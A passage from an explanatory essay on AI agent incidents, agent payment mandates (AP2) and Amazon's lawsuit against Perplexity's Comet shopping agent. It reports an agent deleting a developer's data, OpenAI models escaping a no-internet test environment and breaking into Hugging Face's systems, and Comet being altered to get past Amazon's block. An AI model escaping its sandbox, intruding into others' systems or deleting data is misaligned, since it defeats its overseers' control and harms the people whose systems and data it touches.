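In another case, a developer named Grigorev let an agent both make and carry out changes. He later told readers that this had removed checks that should have prevented a deletion. The agent didn't have to disobey an instruction to ask first, because he had handed over the whole process. Fortune (2026) reports that he recovered his data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff.

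The clearest exception to the pattern is an incident from July 2026 in which the limit was enforced and still failed. PBS reports that OpenAI's models were working in a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access, but they found a way online and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Removing a permission is still safer than telling an agent not to use it, but the barrier can have flaws that a capable agent may find.

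The Replit and OpenClaw incidents don't show how often such losses happen. Both became famous partly because of who was involved. One was an entrepreneur who was posting about his project every day, and the other was a safety specialist whose embarrassment made her, according to Fortune (2026), the most talked-about person at Meta for a day. Agents that ask before deleting an email don't make the news, nor do small losses that someone quietly repairs. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report by Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker, enough to show that these two were not isolated. But Cyera sells data security, which gives it an interest in reporting such cases, and a failure rate can't be calculated without also knowing how many tasks agents completed safely.

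## Agents that shop: signed payment mandates and Amazon's suit against Perplexity

When an agent buys something for a user, both the user and the shop may want some control over what it does. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in 2025, lets a user sign limits on the agent's purchases that the shop and the payment company can check. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, the maker of the Comet browser, is about whether a shop can refuse an agent when the user has agreed to the purchase.

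### What the buyer signs

AP2 replaces the click on "buy" with mandates, which are digitally signed records, so that anyone can detect a later change. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A Checkout Mandate authorises the purchase of particular goods and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate authorises the payment and goes to the "credential provider", the company, such as a digital wallet provider, that holds the user's payment details. Older descriptions of AP2 use the names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".

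Suppose the owner of the small firm tells her agent to buy two concert tickets by Friday, for at most 150 dollars each. If she stays with the agent while it shops, it fills a basket with two tickets at 140 dollars each, and the merchant signs a record of that basket. A screen then shows her the tickets and the 280-dollar total, and she signs both mandates. AP2 calls such mandates "closed" because they cover exactly one purchase.

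AP2 forbids using a language model on the screen where the shopper signs. If a model controlled that screen, an attacker who misled the model could show her one basket and have her sign for another.

With the person present, AP2 adds fairly little, and the specification itself notes that an ordinary checkout page can often do the same job. Mandates are more useful when the person is away. Worldline, a payment company, gives the example of a shopper who wants a limited-edition pair of sneakers as soon as they go on sale next Tuesday, if they cost less than 250 euros. For the concert, a purchase in the owner's absence would go like this:

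1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a basket. The Checkout Mandate covers two tickets to this concert from any of three named sellers, at up to 150 dollars each. The Payment Mandate covers up to 300 dollars. Both expire on Friday night.
2. The owner reads and signs them, then goes to bed. The mandates include the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the agent's private key.
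3. The agent finds two tickets at 140 dollars, and the merchant signs a record of the basket.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for that basket, signs them with its own key and presents them along with the owner's open ones.
5. The credential provider compares the payment with her limits and releases a payment credential.
6. The merchant compares the basket with her limits, takes the payment and returns a receipt.

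A closed mandate is the owner's signed approval, while an open mandate is a permission that companies outside the agent enforce. They must use ordinary code to enforce it, because AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker.

### What the merchant and the payment companies can check

Each closed mandate contains a hash, a short code computed from the merchant's basket. The hash would change if anyone altered the basket, so the parties can confirm that they are dealing with the same purchase without all seeing the same details.

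| Party | What it can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | It created this basket; the basket holds two tickets to the right concert, at no more than 150 dollars each | Whether the owner would have preferred other seats |
| Credential provider, and sometimes the card network | The total is at most 300 dollars, the mandate hasn't expired, and the right agent signed | What is in the basket, if it receives only the hash |
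| Merchant's payment processor | The payment credential belongs to this purchase | Whether the agent understood the request |

Because the checks are divided, only the merchant in this example can enforce the limit per ticket. A total limit of 300 dollars would also allow one ticket at 200 dollars and another at 100. The merchant benefits from the sale, but if it ignored her limit, the signed records would be evidence against it.

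The merchant may also learn that she would pay up to 150 dollars. It sets the price before it sees her mandate, so it can't raise the price of this purchase, but it could remember the figure for the next one. AP2 reduces such leaks by requiring the agent to show each party only the limits that party needs to check.

An agent might also try to use one open mandate twice, for example to buy two tickets from each of two sellers. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the first attempt ended in a rejection. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and the agent may be the attacker. The credential provider can enforce the rule better by recording which mandates it has already paid on.

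### Who bears a disputed charge

If the owner disputes the charge, an investigator can recompute the hash and match the receipts to the mandates. AP2 doesn't specify who must then pay, which depends on the card network's rules, the companies' contracts and the law. The last column below is therefore a judgement about where the evidence would point.

| What went wrong | What the records show | Who would probably bear the loss |
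|---|---|---|
| The tickets cost 180 dollars each | The basket broke a signed limit | The merchant, or the payment company that should have refused |
| The tickets never arrive | A valid purchase and a receipt | The merchant |
| A thief signed on the owner's phone | A signature that looks like hers | Unclear, because the records can't distinguish her from the thief |
| The agent bought tickets for Thursday, and she wanted Saturday | A purchase within her limits | The owner, unless she can recover the money from the agent's developer |

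In the last case, she is in much the same position as when her purchasing agent ordered too much paint, since the merchant could not have known about the mistake. The mandate makes her position worse in one respect, because the merchant now has her signature on limits that allowed the purchase.

AP2 also lets an agent provider sign with its own key in place of the user's, if merchants and payment companies trust that provider. The user then doesn't have to manage a key. But if she says she never agreed to the limits, the main evidence against her is a signature from the company whose agent made the purchase.

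### What a valid mandate doesn't prove

"By Friday" could mean that the agent should buy the tickets by Friday or that the concert should take place by then. If the user meant the concert date but the agent assumes the purchase deadline, it will draft a mandate that expires on Friday and buy tickets for a concert three weeks later. The signatures will be valid and the purchase will be within every limit. AP2 explicitly doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants, so she is protected only if she notices the concert's date when she signs.

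A valid mandate also doesn't show that the purchase was a good one. The agent might pay $150 for a seat behind a pillar when a better one cost $90, perhaps because a false review misled it. If the owner hadn't named any sellers, the agent could even buy from a fraudulent copy of a real site, which could sign its own basket as easily as an honest merchant could.

Tighter limits make these mistakes cheaper, but they also make the agent more likely to buy nothing. If the last two tickets cost 155 dollars each, the owner might gladly have paid the extra ten dollars, but the agent can't buy them without waking her.

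### Who runs AP2, and who uses it

PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard, PayPal and Etsy, supported AP2's launch. Their support shows that large payment companies want a common standard, but it is poor evidence of how many purchases go through AP2. Worldline's guide still refers to "preparing for" the protocol.

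The first version of AP2, 0.1, focused on card payments made while the person is present. The current version, 0.2, added purchases made while the person is absent. Google has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. AP2's website says two of the alliance's working groups will continue the work. According to the unofficial site agentpaymentsprotocol.eu, Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group. CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the group on how agents prove their identity, and Amazon is one of its vice-chairs.

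The closest alternative is Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which also records what a user has authorised. It is only partly a rival, because Mastercard developed it with Google and contributed it to the same alliance, and the working groups are drawing on both. Visa has connected its own agent payment system to ChatGPT, according to the unofficial Universal Commerce Protocol blog.

None of these arrangements lets an agent buy from a merchant that refuses to deal with it. Under AP2, the merchant has to sign the basket and check the mandate, so it must have agreed to take part. Comet can work without the merchant's cooperation because it uses the same web pages as a person.

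### Amazon's claim and Perplexity's reply

Comet is a browser that runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. If the user asks it to buy printer paper on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. It works in her logged-in account, where she can see past orders, use saved payment details and process returns. She can't give it a narrower credential for Amazon, as she could for Gmail, so the Assistant gets far more authority than it needs to buy paper.

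Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's agents were not allowed to use Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. PPC Land reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity deliberately changed how the Assistant identified itself.

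In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal law forbids intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization". Amazon argued that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if customers had given theirs, and that Perplexity was trespassing even if it used "code rather than a lockpick", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

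Amazon had a good precedent in Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could revoke another company's access even though users had shared their login details with that company. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), continuing after a written demand to stop counted as unauthorised access.

Perplexity replied that the Assistant stands in for the user. In a post quoted by Payments Dive, it accused Amazon of opposing people's "right to hire labor". It also said that users' login details stay on their devices (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). That may be true of passwords, but screenshots of a user's account can still reach Perplexity's servers. In its appeal, Perplexity warned that platforms could use criminal law to block competing software that their customers had chosen to install (PPC Land, 2026).

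The comparison with a hired assistant helps Perplexity less than it seems to, because a shopkeeper can usually ban a particular assistant, no matter who sent her. To win, Perplexity needed to show that the Assistant was more like the customer's own glasses or shopping list, which customers use while doing the shopping themselves.

Amazon and Perplexity disagreed about the Assistant's autonomy. Amazon argued that the Assistant acts by itself, on directions from Perplexity's servers, and that its actions are therefore Perplexity's. Perplexity compared it to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout, and argued that software has no intentions beyond the user's instructions.

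### The rulings

In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of Amazon's customer accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered the accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", although she had called the question close. The Ninth Circuit paused the order on 17 March, before it had much effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

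At the appeals hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which would then enter Amazon's computers itself, according to Stockopedia. That comparison favoured Amazon, but the court rejected it on 4 August and threw out the order.

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Milan Smith reasoned for the court that accessing a computer means entering it, and that the law punishes people and companies who do so. Perplexity's Assistant is neither a person nor a company, so the court considered whether Perplexity had used it to enter Amazon's computers. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers exchanged information only with the user's computer, so it was the user who entered Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. Since Perplexity probably hadn't accessed them, the court didn't have to decide whether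 Perplexity needed Amazon's authorisation.

Smith distinguished the Power Ventures case because the court there had only assumed that the company accessed Facebook's computers. That is a fair reading, but it leaves the older rule in place for companies that do access a platform's computers. That rule might well cover an agent that runs its browser in its developer's data centre and logs in from there. Two agents could then have the same autonomy and make the same purchases, but only the one running on the user's laptop would clearly fall outside the hacking law.

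The court was also cautious because judges must read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken the law by accessing Amazon's store, its users might be guilty of helping it, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to criminalise people for using an agent to shop.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the judges found this harm abstract and thought it unclear how much customers would blame the Assistant after choosing to use it. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon's.

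The narrow ruling leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for the Assistant's actions, and whether closer control over the Assistant would count as access. The court adds in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court denied the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

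On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court, which doesn't appear to have ruled on it by early December. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If the accusation concerns which computers communicate with Amazon's, it would challenge the fact the August ruling most depends on.

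Amazon's customers accepted its conditions of use, so a customer who sends an agent may be breaking her contract. To win a claim against Perplexity over those conditions, Amazon would probably have to show that Perplexity had accepted them too, or was legally responsible for leading customers to break them.

### Must an agent identify itself?

The dispute centres on the user-agent string, a short text that a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have revealed when the Assistant was active and allowed Amazon to block it.

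Amazon says companies that buy things for customers should "operate openly" and respect a service's decision not to take part. It compares them with food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which deal openly with restaurants and airlines. A shop that knows an agent is buying could ask for confirmation of a strange order, such as 500 litres of paint, or investigate when many accounts behave oddly at once.

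But a shop can use the same information to exclude competitors. Amazon launched its own agents in 2025, and Perplexity accuses it of caring more about showing people adverts than about making shopping easy. If shops block agents that identify themselves, developers have a strong reason to hide their agents. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would therefore work better if it also allowed large shops to refuse them only for certain reasons, such as demonstrable security problems.

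A user-agent string is also easy to fake, because the software writes its own. AP2's signatures are much better evidence. When an agent buys something while its user is absent, the merchant receives a mandate signed with the agent's key, so it knows that an agent is buying and what limits the user agreed to. This works only for merchants that want agents as customers, but those merchants have little reason to rely on the user-agent string.

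Amazon can also block agents without going to court. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency concerns, including that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Meta had said at the launch that Muse can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them. Amazon evidently recognised Muse without its help, so an agent that doesn't identify itself may only delay being blocked.

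### Two permissions for one purchase

A user can delegate only the access that the service allows her to pass on. If $A_{\text{user}}$ is the set of things the owner may do in her account, and $D$ is the set of things the service lets her hand to an agent, then what the agent may do has to satisfy

$$A_{\text{agent}} \subseteq A_{\text{user}} \cap D$$

The symbol $\cap$ means the items that are in both sets. For Gmail, $D$ includes reading mail, because Google offers a scope for it. Amazon's view is that $D$ is empty for Comet and Muse in its store, although the owner can buy whatever she likes there herself.

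An AP2 mandate for two tickets gives a merchant evidence that the agent's owner agreed to certain limits, but it doesn't oblige the merchant to sell to her agent. A merchant's willingness to deal with agents also isn't evidence that the owner wanted the tickets.

The formula describes what an agent is permitted to do, but Comet shows that an agent may be able to do much more. Once the owner has logged in, the Assistant can use her whole account unless Amazon detects and blocks it. After the August ruling, Amazon probably can't use hacking law to keep an agent within its permissions, at least if the agent is built like Comet. Amazon still has its contracts and technical barriers, and an owner whose agent ignores them could lose access to the account herself.

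Congress could change what belongs in $D$, and Senator Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, on the right to delegate, is an attempt to do so. Such a law would have to specify when a platform may still refuse an agent and who decides whether the platform's security reasons are genuine.
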